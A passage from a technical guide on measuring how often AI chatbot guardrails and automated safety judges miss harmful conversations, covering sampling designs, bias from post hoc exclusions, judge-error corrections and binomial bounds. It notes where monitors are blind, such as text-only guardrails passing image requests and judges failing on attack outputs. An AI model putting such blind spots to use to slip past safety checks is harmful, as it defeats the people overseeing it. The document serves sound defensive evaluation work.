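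These results apply most directly to probes, which depend on the main model for their input. A separate text classifier, like the laboratory supplier's, gives the same text the same score whichever chatbot it is used with, but its records become doubtful when the company retrains it. The 18 comparisons are also not a random sample of updates, so 11 out of 18 is not the probability that the next update will cause trouble. In the first phase, which consisted mostly of changes from base models to instruct models, 8 of 9 comparisons crossed the limits. In the second phase, which covered later updates, only 3 of 9 did. But the phases also used different prompts and input formats, and Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference to the kind of update.

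A company can check with little effort whether an update has changed its guardrail by running stored harmless messages through the new version and counting how many it flags. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, this check detected about 94% of the cases in which false blocks had doubled or halved, and raised no alarm in about 89% of the rest. But it can fail to detect a change in the miss rate. In the Qwen update, the share of harmless prompts flagged hardly changed, while the miss rate rose by almost 5 percentage points.

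If the company has kept the text of its old harmful conversations, running them through the new version as well is the better course. Each old demand then becomes a test that closely mimics a real demand, and a current outcome replaces the outdated one. This works only if the developers did not train the new version on those conversations. It is also less reliable for long conversations, because users might have replied differently if the guardrail had acted earlier.

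### Screening the pilot's records

The laboratory supplier, still an invented example, now gathers all its data in one log. Reviewers judged 240 of the records harmful, and the classifier missed 9 of them. The 240 comprise 120 customer conversations from the six-week pilot (3 misses), 30 from a shorter trial before it (1 miss), and 90 tests by staff (5 misses). People reviewed every conversation in the trial, as they did in the pilot. The company retrained the classifier a few days into the pilot, so the old version handled the trial and the pilot's first 10 demands.

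The analyst writes three rules before looking at which records are misses:

1. Exclude conversations that staff started in order to test the classifier.
2. For each version of the classifier, keep only the first harmful conversation from each customer account.
3. Exclude conversations that went through the old version.

| Step | Demands removed | Misses removed | Demands left | Misses left | Miss rate |
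|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | | | 240 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Staff tests | 90 | 5 | 150 | 4 | 2.7% |
| Repeated attempts | 50 | 2 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Old version | 40 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |

Screening has more than halved the estimated failure rate. But it has also removed three-quarters of the demands, so the 95% upper bound the company can claim has risen from about 6.5% to about 7.7%.

Each step lowered the estimate, which should make a careful reader suspicious. The first step is the easiest to defend, because the staff were deliberately looking for requests the classifier would miss. The third step barely changes the estimate, and the company had no better option because it had not kept the text of those 40 conversations and could not run them again. It can report the result with and without them, as 2 misses in 100 demands and 1 in 60.

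Removing the repeats is the most debatable step. Suppose the two misses among the repeats came from two different customers whose first attempts the classifier had blocked. Then 3 of the 60 accounts (5%) eventually got a harmful conversation through, compared with 1.7% on the first attempt. The 1.7% is a correct estimate for first attempts, and the company should label it that way. If its risk calculation concerns users who keep trying, it should use the 5%.

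### Rules chosen after the failures are known

Almost every miss has something unusual about it that could be used as a reason to exclude it. Suppose the one remaining miss was a conversation in Portuguese. Someone points out that the chatbot officially supports only English, so the company removes all four Portuguese conversations from its 60 demands, leaving no misses in 56. The rule sounds reasonable, and the company has removed demands and misses together as it should, but nobody would have proposed the rule if the miss had been in English.

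The resulting bias can be large. Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is 5%, so that 60 demands produce three misses on average. If the staff find a plausible reason to exclude half the misses they investigate, and nobody investigates the blocked conversations, this leaves about 1.5 misses in 58.5 demands, an estimated miss rate of 2.6%. Even if each exclusion is justified on its own, the estimate is biased because the staff looked for reasons only among the misses, and the blocked conversations may include just as many odd cases.

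The best protection is to write the exclusion rules before anyone sees the outcomes, as the analyst did above, and to hide the outcomes from the person who applies the rules. If a new reason for exclusion comes up later, the same person should search all the demands for it, including those the classifier blocked. The company can then report the estimate with and without the late exclusion. EPRI recommends documenting each decision to include or exclude data and testing how much it affects the result. It also asks for much stronger justification when data are sparse, because removing a single point can then change the result significantly.

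Choosing a start date raises the same problem. EPRI describes a nuclear plant that excluded the years before 1997 from its estimate of how often the reactor shut down unexpectedly, because its performance had improved. The plant could point to specific causes, including programmes to reduce shutdowns and clear its maintenance backlog. Without such causes, starting the record just after a bad run will give a low rate even if nothing has improved.

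Researchers sometimes cannot set a rule in advance. Shire and Kim chose their limits of double and half after seeing the first scores. They disclose this and label the resulting counts as descriptive. A company that adds a screening rule late can do the same.

### Failures removed because someone fixed them

Developers who find a miss will normally fix its cause, and they may then argue that the miss is no longer evidence about the classifier. Littlewood and Wright examined a version of this argument for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997). The utility wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If every failure probability seems equally plausible beforehand, this takes 4,602 consecutive demands without a failure.

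If the software fails during the test, the developers have to remove the fault. One proposal was to then restart the same test from zero. Its supporters considered this conservative because the software's successes before the failure no longer count.

Littlewood and Wright show that restarting is not always conservative, because it also discards the failure. An early failure may be a sign of poor development or an overcomplicated design, and fixing one fault does not remove that evidence. A team that can restart as often as it likes will also pass eventually, even if it never fixes anything. Software that fails on one demand in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of completing 4,602 demands without failing, so it would need about 100 attempts on average to pass.

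Their own rule keeps the failure in the count. The software then needs 6,635 demands in total if it has failed once, and 8,402 if it has failed twice. After a failure on demand 1,000, the repaired version must handle another 5,635 demands without failing, about 1,000 more than a restarted test would require. If the failure instead comes on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, the repaired version needs only 2,033 more demands, fewer than a restarted test would require.

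The same calculation applies to guardrails. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a company needs 59 demands with no misses or 93 with one. If the classifier misses on demand 10 and the developers fix the fault immediately, continuing the test requires 83 more demands without a miss, while restarting it requires only 59.

The laboratory supplier has one miss in 60 demands. If it fixes the cause and deletes the miss, it has no misses in 60 and appears to meet a 5% target immediately. If it keeps the miss, it needs another 33 demands without a miss to meet the target.

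Keeping the miss in the count may be too harsh if the fix works, since the repaired classifier should then be better than its record. Littlewood and Wright accept this and give no credit for the repair. They also do not allow for a repair that introduces a serious new fault. Adding a rule that blocks one more phrase may cause false blocks, but it cannot make the classifier pass anything it used to stop, whereas retraining can. The 59 successful blocks happened before the retraining, so the company should run those conversations through the new version to look for new misses. The new version will probably block the conversation that prompted the retraining, but that conversation should still count as a miss.

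## Finding the misses that nobody reported

Most logs are still incomplete after screening removes the records that should not count. In the invented example, the laboratory supplier's staff waited until the pilot ended, then checked the conversations that the classifier had blocked and very few of the others. Medical statisticians call this *partial verification*.

Another invented chatbot, with much more traffic, handles 100,000 conversations in one month. Its guardrail flags 500, and reviewers find that 400 of these are harmful. The log shows that the guardrail caught all 400 known harmful conversations, but it would look the same if the guardrail had missed 5 others or 5,000. If complaints then reveal two misses, the apparent miss rate is 2 in 402, or 0.5%, which mostly reflects how rarely people complain.

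### Why complaints and incident files fall short

Complaints are a poor guide on other platforms too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note that some Pinterest users don't report content they were looking for. They measure prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy, and find that it correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. A company therefore can't multiply its complaints by a fixed factor to estimate its misses. For example, a new "report" button could double complaints in a month when the guardrail had improved.

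Incident files leave out even more misses. A miss becomes a recorded incident only if the main model answers the request, the user acts on the answer, somebody notices the harm, and somebody traces it back to the chatbot. If one case in ten got through each step, 10,000 misses would produce one incident. A traced incident is still useful because it proves that a certain kind of miss happens.

### Sampling the unflagged traffic

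Social media companies deal with this by reading a random sample of everything. For Meta's *prevalence metric*, reviewers label samples of content views from across Facebook and Instagram, so the result includes violations that the company never caught. For Meta's *precision metric*, they label samples of the content that the company acted on, to find out how much of it really broke the rules. An estimate of a guardrail's miss rate needs both kinds of review:

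1. Review the flagged conversations, or a random sample if there are too many. Here, 400 of the 500 are harmful.
2. Draw a random sample of the unflagged conversations and review it. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 99,500 and find one harmful conversation.
3. Divide each finding by its sampling fraction. The reviewers read about 2% of the unflagged conversations, so the one they found stands for 99,500/2,000, or about 50.
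4. Divide the estimated misses by all estimated demands: 50/(400 + 50), or about 11%.

The last step matters because prevalence alone does not give a miss rate. Fifty misses in 100,000 conversations is a prevalence of 0.05%, but the miss rate is 11% if the guardrail caught 400 harmful conversations and 93% if it caught only 4.

The sample should come from the chatbot's own log of conversations, because the guardrail's log leaves out any conversation that the system never sent to the guardrail. The company needs to find those failures to send a conversation too.

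An estimate that rests on one finding is very uncertain. An exact binomial interval, which the next section explains, puts the harmful share of the unflagged conversations between 0.0013% and 0.28%. That is between 1 and 277 misses, so the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.3% to 41%. The uncertainty would still be large if the sample had contained no harmful conversations. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) covers this situation and cites advice from emergency medicine to use exact intervals or the "rule of three", which sets the 95% upper bound at 3 divided by the sample size. With no harmful conversations in 2,000, that bound allows 149 misses, or a miss rate of 27%. Meta has the same difficulty with its rarest violations and publishes only an upper limit for them.

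Reviewers' mistakes also have a large effect. If they wrongly labeled one in every 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, a sample of 2,000 would contain about two false findings, each adding 50 misses to the estimate. A second person should therefore check every finding. At Meta, two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.

### Reading more where the score is close to the threshold

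Most classifier guardrails score each conversation, and many misses will have scores just below the threshold. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 500 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, and the other 10 are scattered among the remaining 99,000. The company could read all 500 and use the rest of its effort to read a random sample of the others. The table compares some possible results.

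| What the reviewers read | Total read | Harmful found | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all unflagged conversations | 2,000 | 1 | 11% | 0.3% to 41% |
| Larger random sample | 20,000 | 10 | 11% | 6% to 19% |
| All 500 near the threshold and 1,500 others | 2,000 | 40 + 0 | 9% | 9% to 41% |
| All 500 near the threshold and 6,000 others | 6,500 | 40 + 0 | 9% | 9% to 20% |

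With the same number of conversations read, 2,000, the new design raises the lower end of the interval from 0.3% to 9%, because the company now has 40 confirmed misses. It also cuts the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, from about 49 misses to about 26. But the upper end stays at 41%, because it depends on how many low-scoring conversations people have read, and finding no misses in 1,500 of the 99,000 doesn't rule out a couple of hundred among the rest. Reading 6,000 low-scoring conversations lowers the upper end to 20%, about the same as a plain random sample of 20,000 conversations would.

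If nobody reads the low-scoring conversations, the estimate has no upper limit. Suppose 100 users sent harmful requests as images to a guardrail that reads only text, and their conversations scored close to zero. A company that read only the 500 conversations near the threshold would report 40 misses and a miss rate of 9%. The true figure would be at least 140 misses in 540 demands, or 26%, and reading more conversations near the threshold would not reveal the other 100 misses.

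Pinterest's system avoids this by giving every item some chance of selection. That chance is proportional to the item's views multiplied by the sum of its risk score and a small constant. Leaving views aside, with a constant of 0.01, a conversation scoring 0.4 would be 41 times as likely to be sampled as one scoring zero, so the analyst would give it 1/41 of the weight. Items without a score get a typical one so that new content can still be sampled. The score only affects which items reviewers are likely to read, and is not treated as evidence of harm.

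The drawback is that a single low-scoring finding can dominate the result. In the design with 1,500 low-scoring conversations, one harmful case among them would add 66 misses and raise the estimate from 9% to 21%. When Pinterest's measurements jump, the team sends the most influential findings to policy experts before accepting the change as real.

Companies can also use one month's labels to estimate the next month's misses. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) groups content by score, uses labelled examples to estimate what share of each group has the attribute being measured, and then estimates prevalence from the logs alone. In the example, 40 of the 500 conversations near the threshold were harmful, or 8%, so 800 such conversations next month would suggest 64 misses. This assumes that a given score corresponds to the same rate of harm in both months.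 *Calibrate-Extrapolate* calls for analysts to state that assumption explicitly, and Shire and Kim's results on model updates show how easily it can fail.

### Correcting a judge with known error rates

Reading thousands of conversations every month is expensive, so many companies use an *automated judge*, usually a language model with instructions on what counts as harmful. Dobi and colleagues report that using one cut labelling time about 15-fold and cost more than 10-fold, with decisions of comparable quality. A judge could label all 99,500 unflagged conversations, but its mistakes would carry over into the estimate.

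Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such mistakes in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two numbers. *Sensitivity*, s, is the probability that the judge labels a harmful conversation harmful, and *specificity*, c, is the probability that it labels a harmless one harmless. If h is the true share of harmful conversations, the judge will on average label this share harmful:

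a = hs + (1 − h)(1 − c)

Solving for h gives the correction:

h = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose the company has collected 10,000 unflagged conversations with scores near the threshold, and the judge labels 1,100 of them harmful. People have checked the judge on other conversations and found a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected share of harmful conversations is (0.11 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 8%, which means 800 misses instead of 1,100. If the specificity were 94%, the corrected share would be 6.8%. An error of that size is tolerable for many purposes.

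The correction works far less well on the full month of unflagged traffic, where only 50 of 99,500 conversations are harmful. A better judge, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, finds 45 of the 50 but also labels about 995 harmless conversations harmful. Counting all 1,040 as misses would give a miss rate of 72%. The correction recovers the true count of 50 misses if the company uses the exact specificity of 99%, but it gives 162 misses if the company uses 99.1% and a negative number if it uses 98.9%. To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 150,000 harmless conversations, more than the chatbot handles in a month.

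False positives are therefore the main problem when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in 1,000 breaks a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the judge's detections wrong. They write their judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

People can avoid this problem by reading the 1,040 conversations that the judge labelled harmful. They would confirm about 45, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity gives 45/0.9, or 50 misses. This takes about half as much reading as the random sample of 2,000 and finds 45 misses instead of one. The estimate then depends only on the sensitivity.

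The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the new traffic as it did when people checked it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that if those rates hold, the correction remains valid even when the share of harmful cases differs between the checked sample and the new traffic. They also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In their simulations, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the interval from the uncorrected labels almost never did.

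A judge's error rates do not always carry over from one model's answers to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the denominator of the correction, s + c − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and any error in the numerator is divided by it. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. At 0.09, a one-point error in the numerator, measured in percentage points, becomes an 11-point error in the estimate. These were exam answers, not safety decisions, but a company that replaces the main model behind its chatbot has good reason to check its judge again.

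### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines many automated labels with a few human ones without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the traffic, and the judge labels that sample and everything else. The estimate is the judge's figure for the traffic minus its average error in the sample:

h = (share the judge labels harmful in the traffic) − (share the judge labels harmful in the sample − share people label harmful in the sample)

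Suppose the judge labels 11% of 10,000 conversations near the threshold as harmful, and people label a separate random sample of 500. In that sample, the judge labels 56 conversations as harmful and people label 40, so the judge's figure is 3.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 11% gives an estimate that 7.8% of the conversations near the threshold are harmful.

PPI++ refines PPI by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor λ. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the λ that minimizes the variance. By the paper's formulas, with a judge of 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, plain PPI makes the 500 human labels about as informative as 560 labels used alone, and PPI++ makes them about as informative as 840.

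The gain nearly disappears when harm is very rare. Suppose the company labels 2,000 random unflagged conversations and finds one harmful, and the judge with 99% specificity labels 21 of them harmful. Plain PPI gives about 45 misses in the month. If the judge had labeled 19 harmful instead of 21, the estimate would have been about 144, and with 23 it would have been negative. The standard error is about 220 misses, more than four times that of the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this large error by setting λ to about 0.04, which almost ignores the judge. The judge would need far fewer false positives to be worth using here. A false positive rate of one in 10,000 would cut the standard error nearly in half compared with human labels alone.

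Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction if the human-labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic. PPI fails if the company uses whatever human labels it has, such as those for blocked conversations and complaints. It can also fail if the labels come from an earlier month when a different share of conversations was harmful. When Lee and colleagues simulated such a change, PPI became biased but the Rogan–Gladen correction did not. The better method depends on whether the company can more easily defend the assumption that its human-labelled sample is random or the assumption that the judge's error rates are stable.

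Sometimes a judge isn't worth correcting. Lee and colleagues compared their corrected estimates with estimates from the same number of human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, human labels alone gave a smaller variance than the corrected estimates for all seven judges they tried. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the judge they tried gave the better result.

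### How accurate automated safety judges are

Published error rates vary widely, and some papers calculate them in unusual ways. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two safety experts on 270 responses. The judge agreed with them on 234, missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10. The paper divides both error counts by all 270 responses, which gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. Its reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 responses were harmful and 75 harmless, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. Using the published rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the wrong answer.

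Results are much worse on the output of deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for 6,642 responses that four open-weight models gave to harmful requests, most of them produced under attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, four safety judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on another's.

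These figures cover only responses that another automated judge had already called harmful, because the researchers sent no others for human labelling. The set therefore leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right, and it can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed, which is partial verification again. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, although the percentages printed beside these counts are swapped. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and a recent frontier model may do better. Even so, high agreement with people on ordinary test sets clearly did not carry over to attacks.

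A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject and style of the text. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges unreliable on financial advice and better on overt harm such as violence. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed only the style of the outputs in a dataset and found that false negative rates rose by up to 24 percentage points. Judges can also be too strict. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), prompted judges recognised refusals well but overrated the harm in empty replies, such as a promise of step-by-step instructions with no steps after it. A single pair of sensitivity and specificity figures will therefore rarely fit all of a chatbot's traffic, and a company may need separate figures for each main kind of request.

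How a company uses its judge's output can matter as much as the judge itself. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the gate again failed none, although the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. Those notes had no effect because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Its sensitivity to these defects was zero, so s + c − 1 was also zero, and no correction could recover the true rate. Sensitivity therefore has to be measured on the final recorded label, after every step that could lose a detection.

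### When the judge and the guardrail miss the same things

A judge's sensitivity is easiest to measure on the 400 harmful conversations that the guardrail caught, because people have already labelled them. But the estimate depends on the judge's sensitivity to the conversations that the guardrail missed. These may be harder for the judge too, for example if it and the guardrail both read only text, or if both come from the same base model and follow the same written policy.

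Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the caught conversations but only 30% of the misses. It finds 15 of the 50 misses. The company divides 15 by 0.9, estimates about 17 misses, and reports a miss rate of 4% when the true rate is 11%. If the judge recognised none of the misses, the company would report a miss rate of zero.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives direct evidence that judges share weaknesses. On responses that every other judge got wrong, the remaining judge also did much worse than usual, and some judges were right less than a third of the time. For some kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Taking a vote among more judges would not correct such errors, and Zhao warns that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

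PPI is safer when the guardrail and the judge share a blind spot, because its human sample includes cases that both passed. The shared blind spot makes the judge less useful but does not bias the estimate, as long as the human reviewers can recognize the harm. They may not if a conversation uses coded terms or a language they read poorly. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations will contain only about one miss, so it can easily include none from a small blind spot.

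A company can test its judge on misses found in other ways, such as through a fully reviewed pilot, traced complaints or earlier random samples. If the judge recognises 9 of 10 such misses, a 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 55% to nearly 100%. The 45 misses that people confirmed earlier would then suggest a total of 45 to 81, or a miss rate of 10% to 17%. That range holds only if the ten known misses resemble the unknown ones, and misses that led to complaints may be more obvious.

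People therefore still need to read some of the conversations that both the guardrail and the judge passed. If they read a random 1,000 of these each month and found nothing harmful in a year, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 25 hidden misses a month. Adding the 45 confirmed misses would put the miss rate at no more than about 15%, provided that the traffic, guardrail and judge all stayed the same during the year.

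## Estimating the miss rate from the guardrail's own records

After screening, the laboratory supplier in the invented example has 60 demands and one miss. People read every conversation in the pilot, so the supplier does not need to estimate hidden misses. It still has to work out which miss rates are consistent with that count.

### The binomial estimate and the exact upper bound

Suppose that each demand has the same probability q of ending in a miss, and that the outcome of one demand has no bearing on another. The binomial distribution then gives the probability of exactly x misses in n demands:

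P(x) = C(n, x) × qˣ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n demands are the misses. The sample proportion, x/n, is the value of q that makes the observed count most likely. For the supplier, it is 1/60, or 1.7%. The formula still holds when some demands are harder than others, if each is an independent draw from the operational profile. In that case, q is the average miss rate over the profile.

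To find the 95% upper bound, the analyst raises q until a result as good as the observed one would have only a 5% chance. For the supplier, that means one miss or none in 60 demands:

(1 − q)⁶⁰ + 60q(1 − q)⁵⁹ = 0.05

The first term is the probability of no misses and the second is the probability of exactly one. The solution is q = 7.7%. Statisticians call this the exact bound, or the Clopper–Pearson bound, and the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x) calculates it. An exact *interval* also has a lower end and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one, which here gives a range of 0.04% to 8.9%. The ranges given earlier for hidden misses are intervals of this type.

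Many introductory textbooks use a simpler formula, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample proportion. It gives an upper bound of 4.4% here, which is far too low. A classifier with a true miss rate of 4.4% would produce one miss or none in about a quarter of samples of 60. With no misses, the formula gives a bound of zero.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses, not the probability that this classifier's miss rate is below 7.7%. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that when software passes every test, the 95% means it would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so if its failure probability were above the bound.

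If a company has to show that a guardrail meets a target, it should base its decision on the upper bound of the failure rate rather than the estimate. Zhao gives an invented example in which a chatbot may go into service only if the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is below 2.5%. The estimate is 1.8%, but the bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support putting the chatbot into service. The true rate could still be below 2.5%, and more testing might settle the question.

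### When the log contains no misses

With no misses, the equation for the bound has only one term, (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, and the solution is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small q, the natural logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which is the rule of three. For 60 demands without a miss, the exact bound is 4.9% and the rule gives 5%.

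Doctors use the rule for complications that nobody has seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it has gone well so far, and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* limits the rule to samples of more than 30. If 8 of the supplier's 60 demands had involved uploaded files and the classifier had blocked them all, the rule would give an upper bound of 37.5% on the miss rate for files, while the exact bound is 31%. Both bounds leave the miss rate for files very uncertain.

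A company can also choose a confidence level other than 95% by replacing 0.05 in the formula with the chance of error it will accept. The bound is then about 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* suggests that levels other than 95% may be useful for preliminary data.

Solving for n gives the number of demands needed to show that the miss rate is below a target. The last column of the table assumes ten usable demands a week, roughly what the supplier's pilot produced after screening.

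| Target miss rate | Demands needed with no misses | Demands needed with one miss | Time needed with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | nearly 6 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | about 58 years |

Each tenfold reduction in the target miss rate requires about ten times as many demands. A guardrail's true miss rate also has to be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. If the target is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the guardrail has a 22% chance of getting through 299 demands without a miss. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

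The same problem arises with reliable hardware. Suppose a pump fails about once in a thousand demands and its operators test it once a week. They would need 2,000 tests on average to see two failures, which would take about 38 years. Even after 38 years, they would have a 14% chance of having seen none. If they did see two, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.31%, about three times the estimate of 0.1%.

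A count of zero misses is weak evidence of a low miss rate if the search for misses wasn't thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. If the supplier's reviewers recognised only 80% of misses, a count of zero would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n.

The bound is also a poor estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies apply the rule of three to side effects that did not appear in trials but were discovered after the drug went on sale. Regulators prefer this to using the rate of spontaneous reports, but it can make a side effect look more common than it is. After a trial with 300 patients, the rule gives 1% for any side effect that the trial did not find, whether the true frequency is one in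 200 or one in a million. A company that reports a 5% miss rate after 60 demands without a miss is likewise presenting an upper bound as an estimate.

### The Jeffreys estimate

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior and updates it with the counts to get a *posterior*, the distribution that describes how plausible each miss rate is afterwards. A company that does not want to bring in outside evidence can choose a *noninformative prior*, which is meant to have little influence on the result. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Its density is proportional to 1/√(q(1 − q)), and with x misses in n demands the mean of the posterior is

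(x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

This is the sample proportion after adding half a miss and half a successful block to the log. The supplier's estimate becomes 1.5/61, or 2.5%. The posterior's 95% upper bound is the value below which 95% of the probability lies. The table compares the results of the two methods.

| Misses in demands | Sample proportion | Jeffreys estimate | Exact 95% bound | Jeffreys 95% bound |
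|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 60 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 60 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 10 in 600 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 100 in 6,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The choice of method matters a good deal with one miss or none, but hardly at all with ten. The Jeffreys estimate is more useful as a single number because it is never zero and an analyst can put it straight into a risk calculation. The exact bound is safer for deciding whether a guardrail meets a target, because a classifier whose true miss rate is at or above the target will pass an exact test at most 5% of the time. The Jeffreys bound has no such guarantee. It falls below 5% after 38 demands without a miss, and a classifier that misses 5% of demands has a 14% chance of handling 38 in a row without missing one.

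Noninformative priors can also give conflicting results when no events have occurred, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A uniform prior, for example, treats every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With no misses in 60 demands, it gives an estimate of 1.6%, twice the Jeffreys figure. With so little data, no prior is really neutral, and Winkler and colleagues prefer one that openly includes what the analyst knows.

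They also warn that upper bounds and noninformative priors, chosen to be conservative, can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a company (again invented) has to choose between an old guardrail with 30 misses in 1,000 demands and a new one with none in 60. The exact upper bounds are 4.0% for the old guardrail and 4.9% for the new one, so a company that compares bounds will keep the old one. Yet under the Jeffreys prior, there is about a 94% probability that the new guardrail's miss rate is below 3%, the old one's observed rate, so the new guardrail is probably the better choice.

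### Conversations that are not separate evidence

These calculations assume that each demand provides separate evidence, but repeated attempts from one account often don't. Salako and Zhao note that software tends to fail on particular regions of its input space, and that a run of similar inputs can stay inside one such region. If a user writes a series of requests in slang that the classifier doesn't recognize, all of them may get through.

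Salako and Zhao describe such runs with a model that has one extra parameter, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of seeing no failures in n demands is

(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − λ)q/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals q, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − q)ⁿ. A classifier with a 5% miss rate then has a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 demands without a miss. If λ is 0.5, the chance is 20%, and if λ is 0.9, it is 70%. Sixty successful blocks in a row would then be weak evidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Salako and Zhao propose a deliberately cautious way to include doubts about independence in the assessment.

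A simpler correction suits logs in which the demands fall into obvious groups, or *clusters*, such as all the conversations from one user. It replaces the number of demands with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent demands that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of demands in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, the demands are independent and all n count. If ρ is 1, every demand in a cluster has the same outcome, so each cluster counts as one demand. For values in between, one miss raises the chance of another in the same cluster. With a miss rate of 2.5% and ρ = 0.2, the chance that a conversation is a miss rises from 2.5% to 22% if another conversation in its cluster was a miss.

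Suppose a company has 3,000 demands in clusters of 10, with ρ = 0.2. The effective sample size is 3,000/2.8, or about 1,070. If the guardrail missed none of the 3,000 demands, the company can claim an upper bound of 0.28%, instead of the 0.1% it could claim if the demands were independent. Conversations from new users add far more information than additional ones from the same users, because with ρ = 0.2 a cluster never counts for more than five independent demands.

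When clusters differ greatly in size, the loss of effective sample size is larger than the average cluster size suggests. Suppose that, of 100 demands, 51 come from one persistent user and the other 49 from 49 different users. The right value for m is the average weighted by cluster size, (51² + 49)/100 = 26.5, which with ρ = 0.2 gives an effective sample size of only about 16. Using the unweighted average of two demands per cluster would give 83.

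The main practical difficulty is finding ρ, because a log without misses contains no information about whether misses cluster, and a log with one or two contains almost none. The company can try several plausible values and report how the bound changes. For the 3,000 demands, ρ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.14% and ρ = 0.5 gives 0.55%. The company can also avoid needing ρ by keeping one demand per cluster, as the supplier did when it kept only the first harmful conversation from each account.

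The supplier's rule does not catch clusters that span several accounts. Suppose that 20 of its 60 users had pasted the same text from an internet forum. The classifier always gives the same text the same score, so those 20 blocks are one test repeated 20 times. They show that this text is currently common and that the classifier stops it, but if a different text is popular next month, they should count only once. That leaves one miss in 41 demands, with an upper bound of 11%.

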